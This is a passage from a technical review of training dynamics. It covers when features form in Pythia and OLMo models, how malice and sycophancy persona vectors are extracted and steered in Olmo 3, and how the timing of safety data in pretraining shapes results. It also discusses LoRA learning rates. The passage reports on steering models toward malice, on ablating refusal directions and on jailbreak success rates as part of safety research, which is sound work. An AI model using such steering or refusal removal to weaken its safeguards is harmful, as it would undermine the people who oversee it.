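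In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the score peaked between step 512 and about step 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training. The p-values were 0.005, 0.005 and 0.04, where 0.005 is the lowest possible with 200 random shifts. Of 21 dictionaries fitted to Pythia models, 20 gave the same window. The window for the largest model is less certain because it ranked first in only 222 of 400 repetitions with resampled features.

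The window's exact boundaries mean little, because the researchers fixed its width in advance, at a factor of about 3.2 in steps, and only two of their checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000, fall inside it. Simpler measures of movement that don't use the dictionary peaked slightly earlier, in the intervals ending at step 256 or 512.

In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, 1 to 3 percent of the way through the main pretraining stage. The p-value was 0.12, so a peak this high is not unusual under random shifts. The result is compatible with an early reorganization in OLMo 2 but doesn't establish one.

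The readout's rows also began to carry recognizable information about words around this time. Probes trained by He and colleagues tested which rows belonged to each of 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals. In the 160-million-parameter model, the probes' median accuracy rose from 50 percent at the start of training to 87 percent at the end, and all 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000. Papadimitriou and Prince found that distances between Pythia-12B's readout rows matched human judgments of word similarity early on, much as distances between its embeddings did. But the embedding and the readout organized words differently. The correspondence between them was fairly low throughout training, peaking about 15 percent of the way through and then declining.

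The histories of individual features are less reliable than the window. In Pythia-1B, 24 percent of the dictionary's features were strong early and then faded. When the researchers fitted a new dictionary to the same model, leaving out the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02 percent.

### Subject number at step 512

In Pythia-6.9B, the hidden states encoded subject number by step 512, while the model's answers were still at chance. The table compares three tasks, each tested with a probe that reads a single direction.

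| Task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Native readout, step 512 | Native readout, step 2,000 | Native readout, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet": are or is | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| "The judge by the street": appears or appear | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% | 97% |
| "Katherine can't help": herself or himself | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% | 99% |

Dating number agreement from the model's answers therefore gives a later step than dating it with a probe, though the difference is small compared with the whole run. On the first two tasks, native accuracy had risen by the next checkpoint, step 1,000, so the gap could have lasted anywhere from a few steps to several hundred. On the third task, the probe and the answers improved together, so there was no comparable gap.

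Other tasks are harder to interpret. For sentences about who gave an object to whom, the probe was already right 93 percent of the time at step 0, before any training, so a gap between the probe and the model's answers doesn't show that the model had learned anything. Comparisons of two numbers have the same problem, since probes started at 86 to 89 percent. Some gaps lasted until the end of training. For prompts such as "The author that admires the senators", the probe on the final 6.9-billion-parameter model was right every time, but the model's own readout was right only 75 percent of the time.

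A late readout can't fully explain the gap at step 512. He and colleagues also tried the readouts of all the other checkpoints except the final one on these hidden states, and even the best stayed at chance. Some of those readouts came from checkpoints at which the model answered correctly, so the hidden states had to change as well.

The early states may have encoded number along a direction that later readouts don't use. Or the readouts may have responded to number but scored the same verb well above the other in every case. The two-coordinate example has this second problem. Its early margins are −0.8 for plural subjects and −1.2 for singular ones, so adding 1 to the score of "are" would make every answer correct.

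*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses a similar counterexample to show that a successful probe and a wrong answer don't imply that the readout has lost information. Native expression measures only whether the margin is positive, so it can't show whether information was lost. Comparing the average margin after plural subjects with the average after singular subjects would help distinguish the two cases.

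Ravulapalli and Chadha ran a test of this kind on a different task. Their prompts assigned a word to each of six names and later asked for one name's word. They trained one classifier on Pythia-1.4B's last hidden state and another on its scores for the 25 possible answers. On prompts that the finished model got wrong, the hidden-state classifier was right 14 percent of the time and the score classifier 18 percent, so there was no sign that the readout discarded the answer. The test was weak, however, because each classifier had only 20 training examples per answer, and picking one of the six listed words at random would be right 17 percent of the time. At step 1,000 neither classifier did better than guessing among all 25 answers, so this experiment can't explain the early gap in subject number.

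### Training with a slower and a faster readout

Comparing checkpoints of one run can't show the effect of changing the readout's learning speed, so He and colleagues trained four models, each with 31 million parameters, six layers and a width of 256. All started from the same weights and read the same 10 billion tokens in the same order, over 4,769 steps. Three runs multiplied the readout's learning rate by 0.25, 1 and 4. The fourth kept the normal rate but shortened the warmup from 1,430 to 715 steps.

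| Run | Median step at which readout features peak | Step of greatest change in feature strength | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout rate × 0.25 | 128 | 2,048 | 3.405 |
| Normal readout rate | 64 | 1,024 | 3.381 |
| Normal rate, half the warmup | 64 | 1,024 | 3.350 |
| Readout rate × 4 | 32 | 512 | 3.369 |

The readout developed earlier when its learning rate was higher, and each fourfold increase in that rate halved the median peak step. At step 128, the fastest run's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's and 2.08 nats below the slowest run's. The 2.08-nat gap means that the fastest run typically gave the correct token eight times the probability that the slowest run did. These differences had almost disappeared by the end of training.

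The gap between hidden states and answers also closed sooner. In these runs, the researchers measured it with word frequency instead of grammar. They trained a probe to predict which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, from very common to rare, and compared its accuracy with how often the model's own top prediction fell in the correct class. At steps 256 and 512, the gap was largest with the slow readout and smallest with the fast one. It closed by step 1,024 in every run except the slowest, where it closed by step 2,048.

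Swapping readouts between checkpoints also showed that, in this small model, a slow readout prevented predictions that the hidden states could already support. In the slowest run, hidden states from step 256 worked best with the readout from step 512, which lowered their loss by 0.91 nats. This gain remained after the rotation check. With the fast readout, hidden states from every checkpoint worked best with the readout from the same checkpoint.

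The size of the shift fits how warmup works. While the learning rate rises linearly, the sum of the rates over the first s steps is proportional to s², so a readout with four times the rate reaches the same total in half as many steps. This suggests that the readout's timing depends on its cumulative learning rate, although checkpoints spaced at powers of two allow only a rough comparison.

The same arithmetic weakens the finding that a shorter warmup made no difference. Halving the warmup doubles the accumulated rate at each early step, which should move the median peak from step 64 to about step 45. The nearest checkpoints were at steps 32 and 64, so a shift of this size could have been missed. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, did see an effect of warmup when they measured how well the readout aligned with the hidden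 states it received in models with 3 billion parameters. With Adam and a 400-step warmup, alignment peaked at step 887 of 10,000, and it peaked earlier without warmup.

Changing the readout's learning rate also changes what the hidden layers learn, because their gradient passes through the readout. *Get rich quick* (2024) gives a further theoretical reason to expect this: the relative starting sizes and learning rates of different layers help determine whether a network learns new features or stays close to lazy training. Some of the earlier improvement in answers in the intervention could therefore come from hidden states that developed earlier or differently.

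It is also a single small experiment in which He and colleagues trained each model once, so they can't say how much the dates would vary between random seeds. The readout makes up a much larger share of these models than of Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may have less influence in a larger model. The runs stopped while the learning rate was still at its peak, so it's unclear whether the losses would stay so close after the usual decay.

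None of the runs tested a safety-relevant feature. If the results carry over to larger models, a slow readout could delay the first signs of an early feature, such as one for insults, by a few hundred or a thousand steps. A slow readout would matter much less for features that form later. Once Pythia's readout had reorganized, hidden states worked best with the readout from their own checkpoint or a neighbouring one.

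### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can succeed by reading information that the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that such information may be left over from earlier processing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this with a true-or-false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a finished chat model. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27 percent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent.

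He and colleagues have some evidence that Pythia-1B used its information about subject number at step 1,000. They identified the eight dictionary features that contributed most to the choice between "are" and "is" in the final readout. When they removed the corresponding directions from the step-1,000 hidden states, the accuracy of the model's own readout fell from 78 to 50 percent, although the hidden states lost at most 1 percent of their length. But the model was already answering most of these prompts correctly by step 1,000, so the test doesn't show whether it was using this information at step 512, when the probe found it.

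Ravulapalli and Chadha found that changing a model's hidden states can affect its answers more later in training. When Pythia-1.4B gave a wrong answer in their name-and-word task, they pushed its hidden state towards the correct word, along a direction taken from the probe. At step 1,000 this corrected 9 of 324 errors, compared with 5 for a random push. At step 8,000 it corrected 239 of 298, compared with 12 for a random push. They chose a different layer at each checkpoint, so the comparison between checkpoints isn't exact. Also, the model may not normally use a direction that can change its answers.

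Native expression is also limited because it compares only two words. On prompts like "The author that admires the senators", the finished 6.9-billion-parameter model ranked the correct verb above the wrong one 75 percent of the time, but the correct verb was never its top prediction. The dates above therefore show when a model ranks the right word above a wrong one, and don't show when it would produce the right word on its own.

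An immature readout also can't explain every gap between hidden states and answers, since fully trained models have such gaps too. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared how well three language models ranked possible answers to factual questions, both internally and in their outputs. The internal rankings captured more knowledge in all three, with an average relative gap of 40 percent.

A gap between what a model encodes and what it says can start well before the output matrix. Laubrock combined the lower layers of a model from one stage of training with the upper layers from another to find where post-training had changed its answers. Changes in its judgments of whether a human or an AI wrote a text came mainly from weights in the early layers, while changes in its judgments of whether negated statements were true came from the middle layers. Changing only the output matrix's learning rate would not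 directly test either cause.

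## When safety-relevant features appear in pretraining

A feature can form inside a model before it shows in the model's answers, so researchers usually examine the hidden states to find out when it formed. Most of this work concerns ordinary features, such as detectors for plural nouns. Far fewer experiments have tested when directions for malice or sycophancy form, and their results are easier to judge against the general timeline of feature formation.

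### Before and after step 1,000

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to the middle-layer hidden states of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. To check that the length of a feature's direction reflects its strength, they trained probes to detect where the feature was active. Probe error tended to be smaller for longer directions, with an average correlation of −0.87.

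Some features were already present in the random network before training. They weakened abruptly around step 128, recovered, and then faded over the rest of training. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at many different points afterwards. Most of them lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. The maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000 is 66 percent, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints date from that step or later.

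A typical feature's direction also turned by almost 90 degrees at around step 1,000 and rotated slowly after that. A probe trained at step 512 would therefore probably fail at step 2,000, even if the feature exists at both steps.

The loss falls fastest before most features form. Ge and colleagues found that during this period the model mainly learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. They propose that features form once the model has little more to learn from these simple statistics. Pythia's warmup may also delay feature formation, because the learning rates up to step 1,000 add up to only 350 steps at the full rate. Pythia's readout also reorganizes at about this time, and we can't tell from observing Pythia alone which of these changes causes the others.

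Features that reach peak strength later tend to be more complex, but only weakly so. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme). The correlation between rating and time of peak strength was 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

Bayazit and colleagues saw a similar progression in features that affect grammatical agreement in Pythia-1B. Early features responded to word fragments such as "-ans". By 4 billion tokens, one feature responded to plural nouns for people, and by the end of training another responded to nouns formed from verbs. The later features formed after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

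Features can also form before the loss noticeably falls. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), small models learned tasks such as addition and multiplication, and probes could read some intermediate results while the loss was still nearly flat. Many of those results were no longer readable in runs with larger compute budgets, perhaps because those models represented the problem differently.

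### Which features survive

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed individual features through seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint and layer, then matched features between checkpoints if their activations on the same 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a feature with no match at the previous checkpoint as a birth, and one with no match at the next checkpoint as a death.

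They report that births, deaths and other changes were about 40 times as frequent per step in the first 1,000 steps as afterwards. The uneven spacing of the checkpoints may exaggerate this difference. The first two are 1,000 steps apart, the next gap is 9,000 steps, and the later gaps range from 23,000 to 40,000. Separately trained autoencoders never match perfectly, so a comparison can show births that did not happen. If every comparison produced the same number of these false births, the rate per step would appear to fall ninefold after the first gap, even if the network had not changed.

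Features that were active more broadly were much more likely to survive. In Pythia-160M, 43 percent of the features with the most evenly spread activity at step 1,000 lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6 percent of those with the most concentrated activity. A detector for one rare subject would fall into the concentrated group, so its early presence is weak evidence that it will last.

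Stecher and colleagues also identified 51 features in Pythia-160M that stayed stable through at least four of the six checkpoints after initialization. Of these, 37 existed by step 1,000. Removing all 51 at once raised the loss by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 for equally broad but less persistent features and about zero for narrow ones. The uncertainty ranges of the first two figures overlap, but the gap was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the corresponding increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats.

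Nearly all of the effect in the smaller model came from 19 features that respond to text such as damaged characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Removing the other 32, most of which have recognizable meanings, raised the loss by only 0.001 nats. The early features this model depends on most are therefore not the kind a safety researcher would look for.

At step 1,000, the long-lived features were already active on mostly the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones. Researchers who date a feature by the tokens it activates on will therefore place its formation earlier than those who date it by its direction.

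### Induction heads

Ge and colleagues searched Pythia-6.9B for features that correspond to induction heads and to the previous-token heads they depend on. Consistent with this dependence, previous-token features appeared first, between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that depend on the wider context.

These dates apply to features in one middle layer, and the first induction heads may have formed earlier. A feature counted as an induction feature only if it was active when a pair of tokens recurred but not when the pair first occurred, with at least 20 such cases among its 20 most strongly activating text samples. A head that copies less selectively might not produce such a feature. After about step 2,000, Pythia-1B assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one in sentences about Mary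 and John, which suggests that some copying by attention works long before most induction features appear.

### Gradients, probes and answers give different dates

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how sensitive the loss is to a concept at each stage of training. They first trained a probe for the concept, such as part of speech, and noted which directions U it reads. They then computed the gradient g of the loss with respect to the hidden state at many tokens. The share of the squared gradient that lies along the probe's directions is

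$$\pi = \frac{\sum \lVert U^\top g \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g \rVert^2}$$

Hidden states in Pythia-1B have 2,048 coordinates, so 16 random directions would capture about 0.8 percent of the squared gradient. If a probe's 16 directions capture 6.25 percent, that is eight times as much, and the score is log₂ 8, or 3. Wang and colleagues then subtract the score of a probe trained on random labels, because any probe can do fairly well by memorizing individual words. They call the difference Concept Energy.

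They applied this to 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. For concepts with distinct categories, such as parts of speech and types of named entity, the energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. For 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, the first clear peak came before the probe's steepest improvement. For subject-verb agreement, it also came before the steepest improvement in the model's grammatical judgments.

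The same concept can therefore have an early date from gradients and later dates from probes or answers. Some concepts had several peaks, so a single date may not describe them well. A high score shows only that the loss is sensitive to these directions, and it could also be sensitive to a feature that has already formed and that the model uses heavily. None of the 12 concepts concerns safety, but the calculation works for any set of directions and could be applied to persona vectors.

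### Extracting a persona vector from a base model

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) investigated when four traits form in Olmo 3 7B: malice (which they call "evil"), sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Earlier work extracted persona vectors from chat models by telling them how to behave. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had it continue texts about a character called Alex.

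1. They wrote five pairs of opposite descriptions for each trait. For malice, one description has Alex seeking to make others suffer, and the other has him promoting their wellbeing. They combined each pair with 20 situations, such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet.

2. The checkpoint continued each text for up to 64 tokens.

3. GPT-4.1-mini scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept only coherent continuations that matched the description.

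4. They averaged the hidden states over the generated tokens at one layer and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

Here h⁺ stands for texts that show the trait and h⁻ for texts that show its opposite. To test the vector, they added it to the hidden state while the model continued new texts that didn't describe Alex's character:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

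The strength c sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of μ, the length of a typical hidden state. It was 0.5 for malice, sycophancy and impoliteness, and 0.3 for humour. The result is the change in the average trait score over 20 situations with ten continuations each.

Steering shows that the direction can change what the model writes, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses it. As controls, the researchers tried random directions and vectors computed from shuffled labels. Both had effects close to zero, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large.

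The average effects can still be modest. In the finished base model, steering raised the malice score by about 11 points from a baseline of 1.5. The standard deviation was about 27, so the effect varied widely between continuations.

### Malice appears early and humour late

The 17 tested checkpoints ranged from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. The first usable vectors appeared at step 3,000, after 12.6 billion tokens, or about 0.22 percent of training. At earlier checkpoints, the continuations were incoherent or didn't show the trait.

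Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that steering with the malice feature reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens. The only checkpoint they sampled near that point is step 3,000. The effect was therefore already near its maximum when the method could first detect it, and nobody observed its rise. The feature may have formed between 8.4 and 12.6 billion tokens, or earlier, when the model couldn't yet write well enough for the effect to show.

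By step 5,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining, or 21 billion tokens, malice, sycophancy and impoliteness were all fairly easy to steer. Steering for humour had a weaker effect, and the trait had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The researchers attribute this order to how common and how simple each trait is in the training text. That is plausible, but four traits are too few to test it, and humour was also steered less strongly and at a different layer. Humour was easier to steer in their second model, Apertus-8B, so its late appearance may be specific to Olmo 3.

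The early vectors may represent something cruder than the traits they are named after. One example from step 5,000 begins with Alex's manager asking whether a plainly bad new process is an improvement. In the continuation steered towards sycophancy, Alex's clients are happy and love him. Alex never flatters the manager, but the text still scored 79 for sycophancy. This vector may partly represent cheerful text. Human raters agreed with the judge's ranking 91 percent of the time, but they compared only pairs in which one text scored below 20 and the other above 70.

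The setup also makes sycophancy easier to represent than it would be in a conversation, because the model reads a description of Alex as someone who wants to please everyone. An assistant that flatters its user has to find the user's opinion in the text and match it, which depends more on attention. The vector's early appearance therefore doesn't show that a model could represent sycophancy toward a user after 12.6 billion tokens.

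### Early and late vectors for the same trait

At the earliest usable checkpoint, a persona vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector for the same trait at the end of pretraining. The similarity then rose steadily, with the largest changes early on. The early and final vectors are clearly related, since two random vectors in Olmo 3 7B's 4,096-dimensional hidden space would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016. But adding the early vector to the hidden state moves it only about 30 percent as far in the final vector's direction as adding a final vector of the same length.

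A low cosine is less surprising given how much the vector depends on the prompts. The researchers also extracted malice vectors from dialogues and short stories. At the end of pretraining, the vectors from the three formats had pairwise cosines below 0.5, yet each raised malice scores on the other formats' test texts. A trait seems to have several useful directions, and training changes which one this method finds.

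The content of the traits also changed. In the texts used to compute the malice vectors, harm as a means to an end was common throughout, while harm for pleasure became more common early in training. In the sycophancy texts, indirect answers that avoid challenging a problematic view became less common.

### What remains after post-training

Vectors from early base checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, and vectors from later checkpoints steered it more strongly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that these directions come from pretraining and that post-training mainly changes how strongly the model expresses them.

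Olmo 3 has three stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Supervised fine-tuning made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness only. The model became harder to steer towards malice and sycophancy after preference training, and reinforcement learning added little. Since the stages always came in the same order, we can't tell from this experiment whether preference training would have had this effect by itself. A model that resists steering towards a trait may also still contain the feature for that trait.

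Refusal seems to develop after pretraining. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that an OLMo base model rarely refused harmful requests and that removing its estimated refusal direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had a working refusal direction. However, because the base model rarely refused anyway, this test could have missed a direction that existed but had little influence on its answers.

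The results for Apertus-8B, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, support only part of this account. Persona vectors worked at its first available checkpoint, and most early vectors still steered the chat model. But malice vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat model, so only Olmo 3 provides evidence that early malice vectors persist through post-training. The Apertus results also can't confirm that persona vectors form as early as they do in Olmo 3, because the first Apertus checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, almost 17 times as many as Olmo 3 had trained on when its first vectors worked.

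### Starting safety data at different times

Researchers can also change when a model is first trained on text about safety. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, harmful requests paired with refusals, and, in some runs, harmful text with a special tag inserted. This data was introduced at the start of training, after 20 percent of it, or after 60 percent. Until then, the models were trained only on text rated safe. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout.

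The best starting point depended on how the researchers generated answers. Under standard sampling, the model draws each token from its most likely candidates. The alternative, SafeBeam, generates several continuations at once and drops the ones most likely to be followed by the harmful-text tag.

| Test | Sampling | Safest starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Standard | 20% or 60% |
| After instruction tuning | Standard | 20% or 60% |
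| After further training on mathematics | Standard | about 20% |
| The same three tests | SafeBeam | 0% |
| Attack text optimized against each model | SafeBeam | 20% or 60% |

Training only on safe text produced the least safe base model under standard sampling, probably because a model trained without examples of harmful text has little chance to learn what to avoid.

Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes on the finished models to separate safe from harmful web text. The probes did best on models trained with safety data from the start, by a slight margin without the tag and a larger one with it. The tag's effect is partly to be expected, because representing harmfulness directly helps a model predict a tag that appears in harmful text. Better separation didn't always mean safer answers, since models given safety data later were safer under standard sampling.

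An earlier start also means more safety data in total. A model that starts at 0 percent trains on the mixture for 600 billion tokens, and one that starts at 60 percent trains on it for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. But they didn't isolate the effect of timing by training models on the same amount of safety data placed at different times.

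### Persona data from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) controlled the amount of data more closely. They took about 10 percent of the training documents, including all those rated harmful, and had a language model write a first-person comment on each. Each comment applies a written set of values, called a constitution, to its document. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55 percent of the training text.

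Some models trained on the comments throughout pretraining, some only in the final stage, when the learning rate falls, and some in both. The first two groups trained on the same comments. All the models then had the same post-training. The experiment used models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, and models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Advantage of comments throughout over comments only late | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
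|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas with a risky option | about 4 points | 19 points |
| Hard questions about the constitution | about 7 points | 14 points |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | none | none |

In the larger models, comments throughout pretraining also led the models to rank truthfulness and justice highest in the dilemmas, while the other models favoured learning and creativity. Against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, comments in the final stage worked at least as well as comments throughout pretraining.

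The advantage in the dilemmas also depended on post-training. Most of it appeared only when the example answers had the same style and values as the comments, and not with ordinary example answers.

These results are good evidence that late exposure can't fully replace exposure throughout training, at least for values. They don't show that the first part of training is special, because no model was trained on the comments only at the beginning. The learning rate was also falling when the late comments appeared, so they could change the weights less. Comparing a run that has comments only in the first tenth of training with one that has the same number in a later tenth, at a similar learning rate, would separate these explanations.

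*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) confirms that safety text in pretraining can affect a model before any fine-tuning. It reports that attacks succeeded 9.89 percent of the time on an ordinary base model, and 2.92 and 1.01 percent of the time on two models trained with regular safety reflections. Like the other two experiments, it measured finished models, so it can't show when the features behind the change formed.

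### Comparing dates across training runs

To compare runs of different lengths, the table converts the main dates using each model's batch size and run length.

| Event | Step | Tokens | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: readout reorganizes | 512 to 1,600 | 1.1 to 3.4 billion | 0.4 to 1.1% |
| Pythia: most features begin to form | about 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B: previous-token features | 1,000 to 5,000 | 2.1 to 10 billion | 0.7 to 3.5% |
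| Pythia-6.9B: most induction features | 10,000 to 100,000 | 21 to 210 billion | 7 to 70% |
| Olmo 3 7B: first persona vectors | 3,000 | 12.6 billion | 0.2% |

The persona vectors seem to appear first when timing is measured as a share of training, but they appear after most of the early events in Pythia when it is measured in tokens. This is because the first 0.22 percent of Olmo 3's run contains about four times as much text as the first 1 percent of Pythia's.

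Token count seems to be a better measure than share of the training run for when early grammar forms. Bayazit and colleagues found that Pythia-1B's accuracy on grammatical agreement rose from near chance to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. OLMo-1B's accuracy improved noticeably at 2 and 4 billion tokens and levelled off near 33 billion. Four billion tokens are 1.3 percent of Pythia-1B's training run but only 0.13 percent of OLMo-1B's, which is 3 trillion tokens long.

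However, the number of training tokens doesn't measure how far the weights have been able to move. Olmo 3 7B's learning rate warms up over 2,000 steps, so by step 3,000 its learning rates add up to about 2,000 steps at the full rate. Pythia reaches the same total at about step 2,700, after 5.7 billion tokens. By this measure too, the first persona vectors appear after most of Pythia's features have begun to form. The comparison is rough, because the same learning rate has different effects in models of different widths.

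Sam and colleagues' 20 percent start also looks later when measured in tokens. It comes after 120 billion tokens, nearly ten times as much text as Olmo 3 had been trained on when its first persona vectors worked. If their smaller models form persona vectors after a similar amount of text, which nobody has tested, even the 20 percent start adds safety data to a network that already represents malice.

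### Could a slow readout delay the measured date?

The persona method can't find anything until the model writes coherent text, and everything the model writes passes through the readout. Olmo 3's hidden states may therefore have already separated malice from kindness at 4.2 or 8.4 billion tokens, and an immature readout may have kept the method from detecting this. This is an inference from He and colleagues' experiments on other tasks.

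How plausible it is that a slow readout caused Olmo 3's failures at 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens depends on what sets the readout's pace. Pythia's readout had finished its main reorganization after 3.4 billion tokens. If Olmo 3's readout needed the same amount of text, it would have been ready before both checkpoints, and the failures would need another cause. If it needed the same total learning rate, it would have been ready only at about 7.9 billion tokens, because Olmo 3 had a longer warmup. A delay would then be a more plausible cause, at least for the first failure. Immature attention could also have made the text incoherent.

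Researchers could give every checkpoint the same finished texts about a malicious and a kind Alex, so that the test doesn't depend on whether the checkpoint can write fluently. They could then train a probe on the hidden states as the model reads, using different situations for training and testing. If the probe did better at 4.2 billion tokens than at step 0, the feature would have formed before the first usable persona vector. Repeating this in runs with slower and faster readouts would show whether the readout affects the feature itself or only when the feature becomes visible in the text.

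None of the experiments described so far changed the learning rate of one parameter group and then measured when a safety-relevant feature formed. Vashisht and Ramaswamy examined only finished models, He and colleagues measured when other kinds of features formed, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues used existing training runs without changing any learning rates. The link between uneven learning speeds and the early appearance of malice therefore remains an inference.

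## How fine-tuning moves weights unevenly and changes traits

The learning orders described above arise in networks that start from random weights. Fine-tuning continues to train a finished model on a smaller and usually narrower set of examples. That model already has embeddings, attention patterns and, if the results for Olmo 3 hold more widely, directions for malice and sycophancy. Its value-output weights already copy useful content, so its query-key weights can learn from the start of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore change a trait by making the model express an existing feature more or less strongly, without forming a new one, as preference training seems to do in Olmo 3.

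Fine-tuning runs are also short, and many leave the original weights unchanged. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned models on 5,400 examples of code for about 43 steps. They trained only small matrices added to the attention and feed-forward layers, so the embedding, the normalization gains and the readout did not change. If a trait appears late in such a run, the cause can't be that the readout is still learning.

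### Low-rank adaptation

The added matrices come from a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It replaces a weight matrix W with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

W stays frozen. A has r rows and n columns, B has n rows and r columns, and α is a fixed number. A reduces the input vector to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a full-width vector. At width 4,096 and rank r = 32, A and B together have 262,144 weights, or 1.6 percent of the 16.8 million in W. At rank 1, the adapter takes the dot product of the input with one direction, A, and writes the result along another direction, B.

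Usually A starts with small random values and B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at step 0. With x for the layer's input and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, the two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, g\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B^\top g\, x^\top$$

B can learn from the first step, because Ax is already nonzero. A's gradient contains B, which starts at zero, so A doesn't move on the first step. Adam soon gives A full-sized steps, but these have little effect on the output while B is small. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes this as a hidden schedule in which the effective learning rate rises as B grows. A depends on B much as the query-key weights depend on the value-output weights early in pretraining.

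### Why B needs a higher rate in a wide model

The width rules from pretraining apply to A and B separately. A sums over n inputs, so its learning rate must fall as 1/n, as it does for a hidden matrix. B sums over only r terms, so its rate can stay constant, as it does for the embedding.

Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *LoRA+*, derived this by splitting the change in the adapter's output (leaving out the fixed factor α/r) into three terms:

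$$\Delta(BAx) = B\,\Delta A\,x + \Delta B\,A\,x + \Delta B\,\Delta A\,x$$

They call training efficient if, as the model widens, the first two terms stay the same size and neither Ax nor BAx grows. They show that no shared learning rate achieves this under Adam, but a rate proportional to 1/n for A and a constant rate for B does. The table applies the argument to a model widened from 256 to 4,096, assuming that A's steps line up fully with its inputs and dominate Ax.

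| Change from width 256 to 4,096 | Shared rate, constant | Shared rate, falls as 1/√n | Shared rate, falls as 1/n | LoRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for A | same | 4 times lower | 16 times lower | 16 times lower |
| Rate for B | same | 4 times lower | 16 times lower | same |
| Size of Ax | 16 times larger | 4 times larger | same | same |
| Change in the adapter's output per step | 16 times larger | same | 16 times smaller | same |

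A shared rate that falls as 1/√n gets the output right and fails only because Ax grows, which can cause numerical problems. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) derives this same rate for the usual starting values, because it doesn't require Ax to stay bounded. The case against a shared rate is therefore weaker than the word "impossible" in the LoRA+ theorem suggests.

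Hayou and colleagues report accuracy gains of 1 to 2 percent and training up to twice as fast. Llama-7b gained about 1.3 percent on the MMLU exam over the best single learning rate for both matrices, but almost nothing on an easier task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best ratios of B's learning rate to A's were far below the width n, which is consistent with the theory because it gives only how the ratio scales with n, not the constant factor. With B starting at zero, the best ratios were 4 to 8 in RoBERTa, a small language model, and seemed to be 2 to 4 in Llama.

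### How much A learns

Later work suggests that separate learning rates for A and B matter less in practice. Thinking Machines could not improve on equal rates. They point out that LoRA's four main settings (α, the two learning rates and the starting size of A) amount to two under Adam. One is the product of α, A's starting size and B's learning rate, which sets how fast the output changes at first. The other is A's starting size divided by A's learning rate, which is roughly the number of steps A needs to move away from its starting values. At width 4,096, a typical entry of A starts at about 0.016, so with a learning rate of 0.00002 it needs about 780 steps in a constant direction to move that far.

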